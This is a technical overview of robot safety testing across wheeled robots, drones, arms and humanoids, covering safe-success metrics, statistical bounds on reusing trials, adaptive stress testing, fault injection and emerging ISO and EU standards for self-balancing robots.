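Here t_capture is when the camera takes the picture and t_effect is when the resulting action takes effect. With an observation age of 3 s, the example's wheeled robot travels 1.5 m and its humanoid 4.5 m before responding. Pausing the simulator removes both distances, so it hides more danger for the faster robot.

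Results can differ greatly between paused and live runs. RT-Safe, a simulated test on city routes, compared the two on the same hard routes with eight models. About as many live runs as paused runs reached the end, but the live runs had 12.3 times as many collisions, and the share of runs that finished safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. In the *Embodied First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks involving moving objects with pauses and 17 without.

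### Benchmarks that include several bodies

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* compares five benchmarks that involve more than one kind of robot or robot hand. The limitations in the table come from that paper.

| Benchmark | What the robots do | What it measures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotWorld | Manipulation, locomotion, driving and flight | Task success | The bodies have different objectives |
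| Habitat-MAS | Different robots plan a job together | Success as a team | Tests cooperation instead of transfer |
| OmniNavBench | Wheeled, four-legged and humanoid agents follow the same instructions | Navigation | Contains no other kind of task |
| ZETA | Tabletop tasks on bodies left out of training | Task success after transfer | Results depend on how much data from the new robot the model has seen |
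| DexJoCo-X | One policy learns to use seven robot hands | Task success | Leaves transfer to a new hand for future work |

The position paper leaves all five out of its separate list of safety benchmarks and describes them in terms of planning and performance. Navigation tests could fill part of this gap fairly easily. The comparison by Sun and colleagues, for example, also recorded falls and time spent too close to people.

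RobotWorld has the widest range, with 84 tasks from 20 projects. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 19.0% of them, and 63 of the tasks were not solved by any of the five models tested. Astra solved none of the 11 locomotion tasks. These tasks have different goals from the others and may be more difficult, so the result doesn't show that legs are harder for Astra to control than arms or wheels.

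The low scores also make RobotWorld's focus on success a bigger problem for safety, because most attempts fail and the success rate doesn't show which failures were dangerous.

### What to record after each trial

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends sorting trials into four outcomes, according to whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety limit or another important rule on the way. Its main measure is the safe-success rate:

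SSR = safe successes / all trials

The next table uses invented results for two robots that each complete 80 of 100 tasks.

| Outcome | Wheeled robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 78 | 65 |
| Unsafe success | 2 | 15 |
| Safe failure | 18 | 5 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 15 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the robots equally. The safe-success rate is 78% for the wheeled robot and 65% for the humanoid, but this gap still understates the difference in safety, because the humanoid had 30 unsafe trials and the wheeled robot had only 4. A third robot that completed 65 tasks safely and refused the other 35 would have the same rate as the humanoid without putting anyone in danger. All four counts are therefore worth publishing.

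The counts don't measure how bad the violations were. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends reporting the severity of violations, the worst outcome seen, the amount of exposure, and how often people had to intervene. It recommends giving results for each kind of scenario as well as an average, since a robot that is safe in empty corridors may be dangerous in crowded ones. The results should also separate safe failures that were good decisions, such as stopping for a child, from nuisances, such as stopping for a shadow.

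When a test compares different robot bodies, the limits that protect people have to be the same for all of them. A force of 140 N on someone's hand should count the same whichever robot applies it. Limits that protect the robot, such as the maximum torque on a joint, have to differ between bodies. Counting violations of both kinds together would make a delicate robot seem more dangerous to people than a sturdy one.

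Someone also has to decide which trials were unsafe, and language models can be poor judges. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test from a project called SENTINEL in which a language model missed nearly 83% of unsafe runs, either by calling them safe or by picking out the wrong step. The paper recommends an independent checker with access to facts the robot can't observe. In a simulator, the checker could use the exact force of every contact. On real robots, it may need force sensors, extra cameras and a person watching.

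### What 300 trials on another robot are worth

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the probability of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an arm completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. This limit applies to the arm in conditions like those of the test, but not to a humanoid, even one running the same model.

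An engineer who still wants to include the arm trials can give each one a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the 300 trials count as 300w trials on the humanoid. With a weight of one fifth, they count as 60, and the limit rises to 4.9%. Statisticians do something similar with a "power prior", which reduces the influence of older or less relevant data.

| Weight of each arm trial | Equivalent humanoid trials | Upper limit on the humanoid's failure rate | Humanoid trials without a failure needed for a limit of about 1% |
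|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 150 | 2.0% | 150 |
| 1/5 | 60 | 4.9% | 240 |
| 1/20 | 15 | 18% | 285 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 300 |

The calculation is correct for any weight, but the arm data can't show which weight to use. Even a weight as low as one fifth assumes that failures on the arm are informative about failures on the humanoid, which isn't true of falls. If an arm bolted to a bench completed 300 trials without falling over, the discounted upper limit on the humanoid's fall rate would be 4.9%. In the simulations by Pham and colleagues, the Unitree H1 fell more than five times as often as that.

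Using a single weight for all failures is probably a mistake. If the arm and the humanoid have the same camera and vision model, trials on whether the model recognizes a knife might get a weight close to 1. Trials on whether the robot can stop without hitting anyone should get much less weight, and trials on balance should get none.

Only trials on the humanoid can check the chosen weight. If it fails in 4 of its first 20 trials, the engineer should drop the weight and rely on the new trials, because a robot with a true failure rate of 4.9% would fail at least that many times only about 1.5% of the time. If the humanoid instead completes 60 trials without a failure, those trials establish the 4.9% limit on their own. Checking the assumption properly therefore takes about as many trials as the assumption was supposed to save.

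Twenty trials without a failure would be much weaker support, because even a robot that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all of them.

The original 300 trials may be weaker evidence than they seem, even for the arm. Suppose they consist of 30 scenes repeated 10 times each, and a robot that passes a scene once always passes it again. The repeats then add no evidence, so there are effectively 30 trials and the arm's limit is 9.5%. With a weight of one fifth, these count as only 6 trials for the humanoid, and its limit is 39%.

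## Searching for failures and reusing what the search finds

A robot may pass 300 trials because it is safe, or because none of them contained the situation that makes it fail. Engineers can run many more trials in a simulator, but random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. A search algorithm can find them in fewer runs by using earlier results to choose what to try next.

### Adaptive stress testing

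Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe an algorithm that looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. It controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of a pedestrian, and repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm chooses a disturbance x, given the current state s.
2. The simulator calculates how the robot and its surroundings respond.
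3. The algorithm receives a reward and chooses the next disturbance.
4. When the run ends, the algorithm updates its estimates of which disturbances are worth trying and starts again.

Its objective is to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

where p(x | s) is the probability that the disturbance would occur naturally in that state. Without this term, the search would produce many useless results, because almost any car can be made to crash. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it.

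The algorithm learns to meet this objective by maximizing its total reward. Each disturbance adds log p(x | s), which is more negative for less likely disturbances. Ending in failure adds a constant R_E, while ending without one subtracts the "miss distance" d, which measures how close the run came to failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward, provided that R_E is large enough.

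The simple pedestrian model in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how strongly likelihood affects the search. At each time step, the pedestrian has a 0.01 probability of accelerating in each of four directions and otherwise keeps its velocity. Each extra acceleration therefore makes a sequence 96 times less likely, so a collision that needs two accelerations is about 885,000 times as likely as one of the same length that needs five.

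The algorithm doesn't need access to the robot's code. If it can't read the simulator's state either, it can choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator and replay them to return to an earlier point. The method is therefore fairly easy to connect to a new simulator.

But the search can't prove that a robot has no failures, and it treats all failures as equally bad. Once it finds a failure, it looks only for a likelier one. A car that touches a pedestrian at 1 m/s counts the same as one that hits a pedestrian at 15 m/s, so the most likely failure may not be the one that matters most.

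### From aircraft to cars, drones and legged robots

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for near mid-air collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported the results to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, which required a definition of failure that didn't depend on collisions. In one failure, a curved part of the predicted path extended about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

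*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. It compared tree search, the technique used for ACAS X, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it found them more efficiently than tree search did. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the algorithm controls both the acceleration of pedestrians at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors.

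*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents the method as suitable for autonomous systems in general, but examples of its use on drones and legged robots are harder to find. Researchers have mostly tested these robots with related methods that don't look for the most likely failure.

For drones, *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to automate system tests, and distinguishes this from stress testing. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) describes a simpler procedure that increases a disturbance until the controller's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%, or the disturbance reaches its maximum. One test raises the maximum payload from zero to twice the drone's own mass in steps of 50%. The procedure works well for finding the limit for one disturbance, but it could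 miss a failure that occurs only when a moderate gust hits at a particular moment.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) shows that a search can find failures in a four-legged robot that standard tests miss. Four standard tests produced no failures in 1,000 simulated trials, but a learned adversary that pushed the same robot made it fall every time. The two results are compatible because a robot with a fall rate of about 0.3% under the standard tests could still complete 1,000 trials without falling. The adversary's success shows that a dangerous sequence of pushes exists, but not how often the robot would encounter it.

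Physical tests allow far fewer attempts. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) describes a machine that pushes a real legged robot, with the pressure rising from about 50 to 95 psi. The tests stop after two failures in a row to avoid damaging the robot, which is also attached to an overhead rail. One of the three walking controllers could not walk on the spot, so the researchers could not start every test in the same way.

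### What can be reused, and what has to be rebuilt

The search algorithm can be the same for all these robots. Engineers have to rebuild most of what surrounds it:

| Part | Drone | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Gusts | Pedestrians' movements | Pushes |
| Basis for its probabilities | Wind measurements | Recordings of pedestrians | Records of how people bump into robots |
| Simulator | Air, rotors and flight controller | Tyres, brakes and traffic | Joints, foot contacts and balance controller |
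| Failure | Hits the ground or an obstacle | Hits a pedestrian | Falls or hits someone |
| Miss distance | Smallest clearance | Smallest gap to the pedestrian | Smallest balance margin |
| Search algorithm | Reusable | Reusable | Reusable |

The probabilities may be the hardest part to supply for a humanoid. Wind and traffic are common enough to measure, but few people have been around humanoids, so there is little data on how often people bump into them. If engineers guess the probability of a hard push, the search will still return a "most likely" failure, but its ranking of failures will depend on their guess.

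The reward also needs adjusting. Suppose a run has 20 steps, R_E is zero, and a push has the same probability as one of the pedestrian's accelerations. A failure that needs two disturbances scores about 9.1 points less than doing nothing, before the miss distance is subtracted. If the car would otherwise miss the pedestrian by 12 m, causing the collision scores better. If the humanoid would otherwise keep a balance margin of 5 cm, entered as 0.05 m, doing nothing scores better. Someone who copied the car's settings might therefore conclude that the humanoid never falls. Engineers can fix this by choosing a larger R_E.

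The likelihoods can't be used to rank the two robots either, because they depend on how many steps the simulator uses. In the pedestrian model, doing nothing for 20 steps has a probability of 0.44. If another simulator divides the same period into 200 steps but keeps the probability for each step, doing nothing for that period has a probability of 0.0003.

### Injecting faults with EAST

Besides disturbing the robot from outside, engineers can inject faults by deliberately breaking part of the robot or corrupting its inputs. *EAST* injects faults based on published safety failures into a digital twin, a simulation that closely represents a physical system.

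The researchers reviewed 107 entries from 15 papers. The 81 entries they kept, which exclude reports of task failure alone, cover six observable kinds of safety failure and one contextual dimension:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Unsafe contact or collision | 13 |
| Failure to grasp or hold an object | 6 |
| Unsafe release, placement or containment | 8 |
| Wrong target, role or meaning | 4 |
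| Wrong timing, control or order of actions | 6 |
| Unsafe preconditions, access or recovery | 6 |
| Contextual hazard, such as obeying a harmful instruction | 38 |

A contextual hazard can accompany any of the other six. If a robot lets go of a knife above someone's hand, for example, the release is the observable failure and the hand below is part of the context.

*EAST* can inject a fault in eight ways. It can hide the target from the camera, omit it from the instruction, swap the roles of two objects, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay an arm, or mistime a handover between two arms. After each run, the software checks separately whether the fault took effect, whether the robot encountered the intended danger, whether it broke a safety rule, and whether it finished the task.

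These checks matter because an injected fault may take effect without the robot ever encountering the intended danger. In 1,600 runs with faults, every fault took effect, but the robot encountered the danger in only 77% of runs. It broke a safety rule in 44% of runs and failed the task without breaking one in another 23%.

All the tests used one robot body, a simulated two-armed ALOHA-AgileX. It performed six tasks, such as opening a microwave and passing a block between its hands, under two policies, ACT and RDT. Some faults didn't apply to every case, because ACT takes no language instructions and only one task involves a handover. This left 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault.

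The researchers then gave each testing strategy a budget of 600 tests, spread over five repetitions:

| Strategy | Valid tests | Valid tests that broke a safety rule | Distinct patterns of safety failure | Combinations validly tested per repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EAST* | 515 | 182 (35%) | 27 | 63 of 74 |
| Random choice of permitted faults | 546 | 197 (36%) | 39 | 53 to 59 of 74 |
| First fault that fits a rule | 600 | 248 (41%) | 8 | 12 of 74 |
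| Random changes to the scene | 600 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

*EAST* covered the most combinations, but random choice found slightly more violations and 12 more distinct patterns. The rule-based strategy found the most violations by repeating nearly the same tests. Broad coverage is useful to a team that wants to show it has tried every kind of fault, but random choice would have been better for finding as many different failures as possible.

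One reason may be that *EAST* fixes its list of tests in advance and never uses earlier failures to choose later tests. This makes the tests easy to reproduce, but the method doesn't search the way adaptive stress testing does. In follow-up checks of eight selected cases, the safety-related behaviour was the same in all 80 replays that changed the policy's random seed.

The zeros in the last row are weak evidence of safety. A run counts as a safety failure only if the robot first encounters the danger that the injected fault was meant to create. Runs without such a fault have no intended danger, so it seems they could never count as safety failures, whatever the robot did. The 600 runs with no changes also scored zero, probably for the same reason.

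The robot violated safety rules in 67 or 68 of 200 runs under each of five very different faults: omitting the target, swapping roles, moving an object, changing its friction and delaying an arm. The similar counts could be a coincidence, but the robot may also have broken the same rules without any fault, so it is hard to tell how many violations the faults caused. Applying the same safety checks to the unmodified runs would help to answer this.

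Some violations were mild. In one case, the researchers changed an instruction from putting a container on a plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot released an object farther from its proper position than the limit of 5 cm horizontally or 3 cm vertically, but later passed the original task's success check. Across the three strategies that injected faults, 281 runs completed the task despite a violation, but a misplaced container is much less serious than a collision with a person.

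The researchers list other robot bodies as future work. Faults such as hiding a target or delaying a command would make sense for almost any robot, since a car can lose sight of a pedestrian or brake late. The gripper override doesn't apply to most cars and drones because they have no gripper, and none of the eight faults tests whether a humanoid keeps its balance.

*Failing Gracefully* describes a simulator, FailBench, that supports a wheeled Jackal, a Fetch mobile robot with an arm, and a fixed Franka arm. Its fault injector lists 19 faults in the motors, sensors, gripper and power supply, such as a locked joint, a drifting sensor or a sudden loss of power. It changes the physical simulation directly instead of only adding noise to the commands, then records where the robot makes contact and with how much force. Engineers could use it to cut the power to all three robots and compare the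 results. The paper's example is an arm that hits a table after its shoulder joint shuts down, so it does not compare different robots.

### Reusing a search on another system

The most ambitious kind of reuse would carry over a search's findings as well as its code. For example, if side winds caused most of one drone's failures, a search on the next drone could start with side winds.

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method of choosing test conditions finds failures faster than another when averaged over every possible robot. Suppose there are three test conditions, and every combination of passes and failures is equally likely. That gives eight possible robots, and each condition makes four of them fail. Whichever condition the tester tries first, the chance of a failure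 is 50%, and the result gives no information about the other two.

The theorem extends this to all search orders over the same conditions. No order is better than random when averaged over every possible robot. A condition that is especially dangerous for one robot must be less dangerous for some other robot.

Real robots are more predictable than the completely unknown systems in Weng and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a tester can push a robot with four different strengths, and a robot that falls at one strength also falls at every greater one. Only five kinds of robot are then possible, and four of them fall under the strongest push, compared with one under the weakest. If all five are equally likely, it makes sense to start with the strongest push. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that practical successes don't contradict their theorem, because real tests rarely involve such systems. Whether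 a search on an old robot helps with a new one therefore depends on how much the two robots have in common.

Corso and Kochenderfer measured how much reusing earlier searches can help when the systems are closely related. They tested this in a simple grid game and in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian. In each setting, they used a series of improving versions of a system and a set of systems that were about equally good but failed differently. In the driving simulation, the series was ten versions of a car whose blind spot narrowed from 30° to 6°, and the set was nine cars with blind spots in different directions.

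A search learns a function Q that estimates how promising each disturbance is in a given state. The new search combines the functions from k earlier searches with one that it learns from scratch:

Q(s) = w₀(s)Q_base(s) + w₁(s)Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)Q_k(s)

The weights w add up to 1 and depend on the state. The new search learns them too, so it can rely on an old result in some states and ignore it in others.

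For the improving cars, reusing earlier searches sometimes cut the training steps needed to match a search from scratch by more than a factor of ten. For the improving grid players, it cut them by up to 50%. These figures don't count the earlier searches themselves, which is reasonable if a company has already run them to test its previous versions.

A simpler approach, retraining only the last layer of the previous network, gave the search a better start. But in three of the four experiments, it did not match a search from scratch within the same number of steps.

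The systems differed mainly in version or behaviour. The cars with different blind spots come closest to a change of body, because sensors are part of the body, but their size, brakes and dynamics stayed the same. Corso and Kochenderfer also kept the same state variables and list of disturbances throughout. A network trained on the positions and velocities of a car and a pedestrian can't take a humanoid's joint angles as input, and its output doesn't include a push to the shoulder. Someone would first have to work out which states and disturbances correspond, and the results don't show how well that would work.

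### When old knowledge makes the search worse

Reuse can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. In the grid game with different players, combining the old functions unchanged took more training steps than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer solved this by letting the new search also learn how to transform each old function's inputs and outputs. An old solution could then help even if the new player's weakness was, for example, a mirror image of the old one. This search needed up to 50% fewer steps than one from scratch.

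Negative transfer is more dangerous when it makes a search miss failures unnoticed than when it slows the search down, because engineers can at least notice a slow search. Suppose they find that a wheeled delivery robot sometimes hits people who step out suddenly, but that a light bump from the side never causes a failure. They then use these results to guide a search on a humanoid. The new search covers many cases of people stepping out and few bumps, although a bump in mid-stride may make the humanoid fall. It still finds plenty of collisions, so the engineers have little reason to suspect that it has missed anything.

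The function learned from scratch offers some protection, but only if the search tries disturbances that the old functions rate poorly. Corso and Kochenderfer also chose some disturbances at random, decreasing the share from 100% to 10% during the search. Choosing individual steps at random may rarely produce a long sequence that the old results discourage. It would be safer to also do some complete runs without using the old results.

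The next table shows the possible drawback of this when the search is limited to 1,000 runs. In this invented example, the new robot has two failures. It shares one with the old robot, and a guided run has a 0.5% chance of finding it, compared with 0.05% for an unguided run. The other occurs only in the new robot. An unguided run has a 0.5% chance of finding it, and a guided run never does.

| Share of unguided runs | Chance of finding the shared failure | Chance of finding the new failure |
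|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 20% | 98% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 100% | 39% | 99% |

Reserving 20% of the runs slows the search for shared failures very little here. In general, if guidance makes a search k times faster at finding these failures, reserving a share r of the runs reduces the speed-up to (1 − r)k + r. A tenfold speed-up becomes 8.2-fold with a 20% reserve and 5.5-fold with a 50% reserve.

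Failures that random runs seldom find require a larger reserve of runs. Engineers need about 600 unguided runs for a 95% chance of finding the new failure in the example. If the failure were ten times rarer, they would need about 6,000, which is a 20% reserve in a total budget of 30,000 runs. They could instead spend the reserve on a new adaptive search, which would learn from the new robot's near misses without using the old robot's results.

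A search could also target failures that occur in one system but not in another. Lee and colleagues describe a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two simulators side by side and rewards such failures. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was designed to replace. The same method might find failures peculiar to a new robot, with an old one as the baseline. Both robots must be able to face the same disturbances, so the method would suit two humanoids better than a humanoid and a car.

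None of these remedies can find a failure caused by a disturbance that the search isn't allowed to use. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* retrained a four-legged robot's controller to withstand the pushes that had made it fall, then trained a new adversary that could push sideways in both directions. The new adversary found a remaining weakness by pushing in the direction that the earlier attack had not used. Similarly, a search that moves from a wheeled robot to a humanoid needs to include any pushes, stairs and slippery floors that the old tests left out.

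## Standards and incident reports for arms, cars, drones and humanoids

A search can find only the kinds of failure its engineers thought to include. Safety standards exist partly to stop engineers from overlooking the obvious ones. Under ISO 12100, the starting point for most machines, the maker first states the machine's limits, such as who will use it and where, then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each one and reduces any risk that is too high. Finally, the maker checks that the protective measures work and haven't created new hazards.

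ISO 12100 also gives an order of preference for reducing risk. If an arm can pinch a finger, the designer should first try to reshape the joint so that a finger doesn't fit. A guard or sensor is the next choice, and a warning label is the last. The same reasoning works for a drone's rotors.

Many standards also measure reliability similarly. A safety function detects a dangerous condition and responds to it, for example by stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. The general standard IEC 61508 grades these functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13849 does the same for machinery, and ISO 26262 adapts the approach for cars. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, notes that ISO 10218 requires the most important safety functions of industrial robots to reach Performance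 Level d. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

### What a maker has to prove

The steps are similar for different machines, but the evidence at the end is not:

| Machine | Main documents | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | The arm's safety functions are reliable enough, and the whole installation around it is safe |
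| Driverless truck or cart | ISO 3691-4 (2023) | It detects people in its path, stops in time and stays upright with its load |
| Road vehicle | ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO 21448 (2022) | Neither faults nor the limitations of a fault-free system create unreasonable risk |
| Drone on a higher-risk flight | SORA 2.5 | The risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft is acceptable for that operation |

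The maker of a robot arm and the company that installs it share the safety work. A drone's operator does much of this work, because the same drone is more dangerous over a crowd than over a field.

ISO 21448, a standard for cars, requires makers to look for shortcomings that can cause danger even when no part has broken, and for the conditions that expose them. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. A calculation of component failure rates would not include the resulting crash.

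Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need a similar approach. A humanoid's balance depends on its task and surroundings, so they think a success rate describes its stability better than a number of failures per hour. Suppose a humanoid falls once every 1,000 hours with all its parts working. Its emergency stop could meet Performance Level d, but the humanoid would still fall at least 1,000 times as often as that level allows a safety function to fail. In this respect, testing a humanoid is more like testing an automated car than testing a robot arm.

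They also treat balancing as part of the robot's safety system, so every update to the walking controller would change a safety function and might require new tests.

Self-balancing robots in factories still have no published ISO safety standard of their own. According to the proposal ISO considered for one, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces. Prather and Keller identify one US standard, R15.08-1, whose scope could include legged robots, but it addresses only the danger that a payload tips the robot over.

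ISO is also preparing a broader standard, working draft 25874, which sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. But it excludes all airborne robots and any robot already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, so it won't give arms, drones and humanoids a single set of rules.

### Grouping robots by balance instead of appearance

ISO 25785-1, now a committee draft, is intended to fill the gap in standards for self-balancing robots. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many arms, legs or wheels they have. ISO 26058-1, a working draft for other industrial mobile robots, explicitly leaves self-balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

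Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the industry had struggled to agree on a definition of "humanoid". Whether a robot falls over when it loses power is easier to settle and matters more for safety.

China's draft plan uses appearance instead. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the plan defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. The two approaches can classify the same robot differently:

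| Robot | Within the scope of ISO 25785-1? | Humanoid under China's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged humanoid in a factory | Yes | Yes |
| Human-like upper body on a stable wheeled base | No | Probably |
| Four-legged robot in a factory | Yes | No |
| Balancing cart with two wheels in a factory | Yes | No |
| Two-legged humanoid in a home | No | Yes |

ISO 25785-1 excludes airborne robots, although a hovering drone also needs active control to stay up. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, too. If a company first steers its humanoids remotely and later lets them walk on their own, the robots would come within the standard's scope without any change to their bodies.

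Franklin said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard, with publication planned for about May 2028. By mid-2026, the project had reached the committee draft stage. A wider round of comments and votes comes next, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work. Novanta also says the group wants to specify safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

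The IEEE study group proposes classifying every robot on several scales and avoiding a definition of "humanoid" altogether. One scale covers movement:

- **Level 0:** fixed to its surroundings, like an arm on a bench.
- **Level 1:** mobile and stable when switched off, like a cart.
- **Level 2:** needs active control to stay upright.
- **Level 3:** also steps or jumps to keep its balance.
- **Level 4:** can climb or hold on, for example by using a handrail.

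Another scale describes what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss. At Level 0 it cuts the power, and at Level 1 it applies brakes. At Level 2 it curls up, and at Level 3 it looks around and moves to a safe state. At Level 4 it always moves so that a failure won't endanger anyone nearby.

A higher level on this scale doesn't necessarily mean a safer robot. An arm that applies its brakes is at Level 1 and may be safe, while a humanoid that curls up on top of a child is at Level 2. The proposal also rates a robot by its best possible response, which may not be the one it uses in an emergency. A humanoid that normally finds a clear place to sit down might collapse if its battery fails. The study group partly addresses this with a sublevel for robots that keep enough power in their joints to reach safety after the main supply fails.

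The group's proposed stability tests include pushing a standing robot, making it walk over uneven ground, loading it with different weights and deliberately making it fall. Work on some of these tests has since advanced. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the publication of an international standard for testing how legged robots walk on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Performance tests only measure what a robot does, so someone still has to decide how many falls are acceptable in a warehouse full of people.

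### What European law adds

Standards are usually voluntary, but companies must comply with the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. Publication of ISO 25785-1 is planned for about 16 months later, so makers of industrial humanoids will have to show that they meet the regulation's general safety requirements without a dedicated ISO standard to follow. DIN, the German standards body, has started a project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

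The regulation doesn't require an outside assessor for every humanoid. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that always need one, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This category depends on the component rather than the robot's body, but the body may affect which components qualify. If regulators accept that balancing is a safety function, a learned walking controller might qualify, while the route planner on a wheeled base might not. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

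The regulation also introduces a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, explains that this person must be able to stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. For a parked cart, stopping and reaching a safe position may be the same command, but a humanoid's designers would have to provide them separately.

### Moving a safety case from wheels to legs

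A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a company has a safety case for a wheeled robot that carries 10 kg boxes around a warehouse, and then wants a humanoid to do the same job. The humanoid has the same laser scanner, emergency-stop circuit and route-planning software. It is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, the averages in Prather and Keller's report.

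| Claim about the wheeled robot | On the humanoid | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only trained staff can enter the area | Carries over | The doors and access rules are the same |
| The route planner never sends two robots down the same aisle | Carries over | The planner assigns aisles in the same way |
| The emergency-stop circuit meets Performance Level d | Carries over | The circuit is the same |
| The scanner detects a person 4 m ahead | Needs new evidence | The scanner now sways as the robot walks |
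| The robot stops before it reaches that person | Needs new evidence | Walking and braking are different |
| Cutting the power puts the robot in a safe state | Becomes false | The humanoid may fall |
| Someone standing 1.2 m to the side is out of reach | Becomes false | A falling robot can reach at least 1.6 m |
| A 10 cm kerb keeps the robot out of the packing area | Becomes false | The humanoid can step over it |
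| A dropped box falls no more than 40 cm | Becomes false | The humanoid carries it at chest height |

A correct claim about an emergency stop can support a wrong conclusion when the robot changes. The original argument was that a fault won't hurt anyone because the stop works and stopping is safe. The stop still works on the humanoid, and the company can reuse the reliability calculation. But the stop cuts the power, which would make the humanoid fall, so stopping is no longer safe. A reviewer who checked only whether each piece of evidence was still valid could miss this.

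The company can't fix the case by claiming that the humanoid never falls. Prather and Keller say that makers of such robots can't eliminate the hazard, only reduce the risk and evaluate what remains. Keeping people at least 2 m away would restore much of the old argument, but in a 2.4 m aisle nobody could then work beside the robot. Without that separation, the company needs evidence about how often the robot falls, whether it can fall away from people, and how badly it would hurt someone it landed on.

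Prather and Keller note that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take a quick step or swing an arm to avoid falling. Even if that movement prevents the fall, it could injure someone standing close by.

UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023, is the best-known standard that requires a safety case. It lists topics that the argument must cover but sets no pass mark, such as a number of miles without a crash. It also calls for companies to keep checking their assumptions after the product is in use. For the humanoid, the company might record falls per 1,000 hours and reopen the case if the rate was higher than it had assumed.

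UL 4600's title refers to "autonomous products", and UL's early descriptions of it mentioned mining and farm machines and light drones as well as cars. In practice, it is mainly a standard for road vehicles, and the 2023 edition added material on self-driving trucks. Its method would suit a humanoid, but its detailed lists would need new entries on balance, grasping and physical contact with people. No published safety case for a humanoid appears to have used it.

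### Who has to report an accident

Once robots are in use, accident reports can show whether the claims in a safety case were right. In the US, three federal agencies collect most of the relevant reports: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for automated cars, the Federal Aviation Administration for drones, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for injuries at work. The column for cars describes NHTSA's order as amended in June 2025.

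| | Automated cars | Small drones | Injuries at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | The pilot in command | The employer |
| What they report | Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or cause certain damage | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and losses of an eye |
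| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes, and a monthly report for some others | 10 days | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
| Useful fields | Software version, speed, road, weather and a description | Registration number, injuries, damage and a description | The injury and a short description |
| Exposure | No total mileage | No total flight hours | None in the report |

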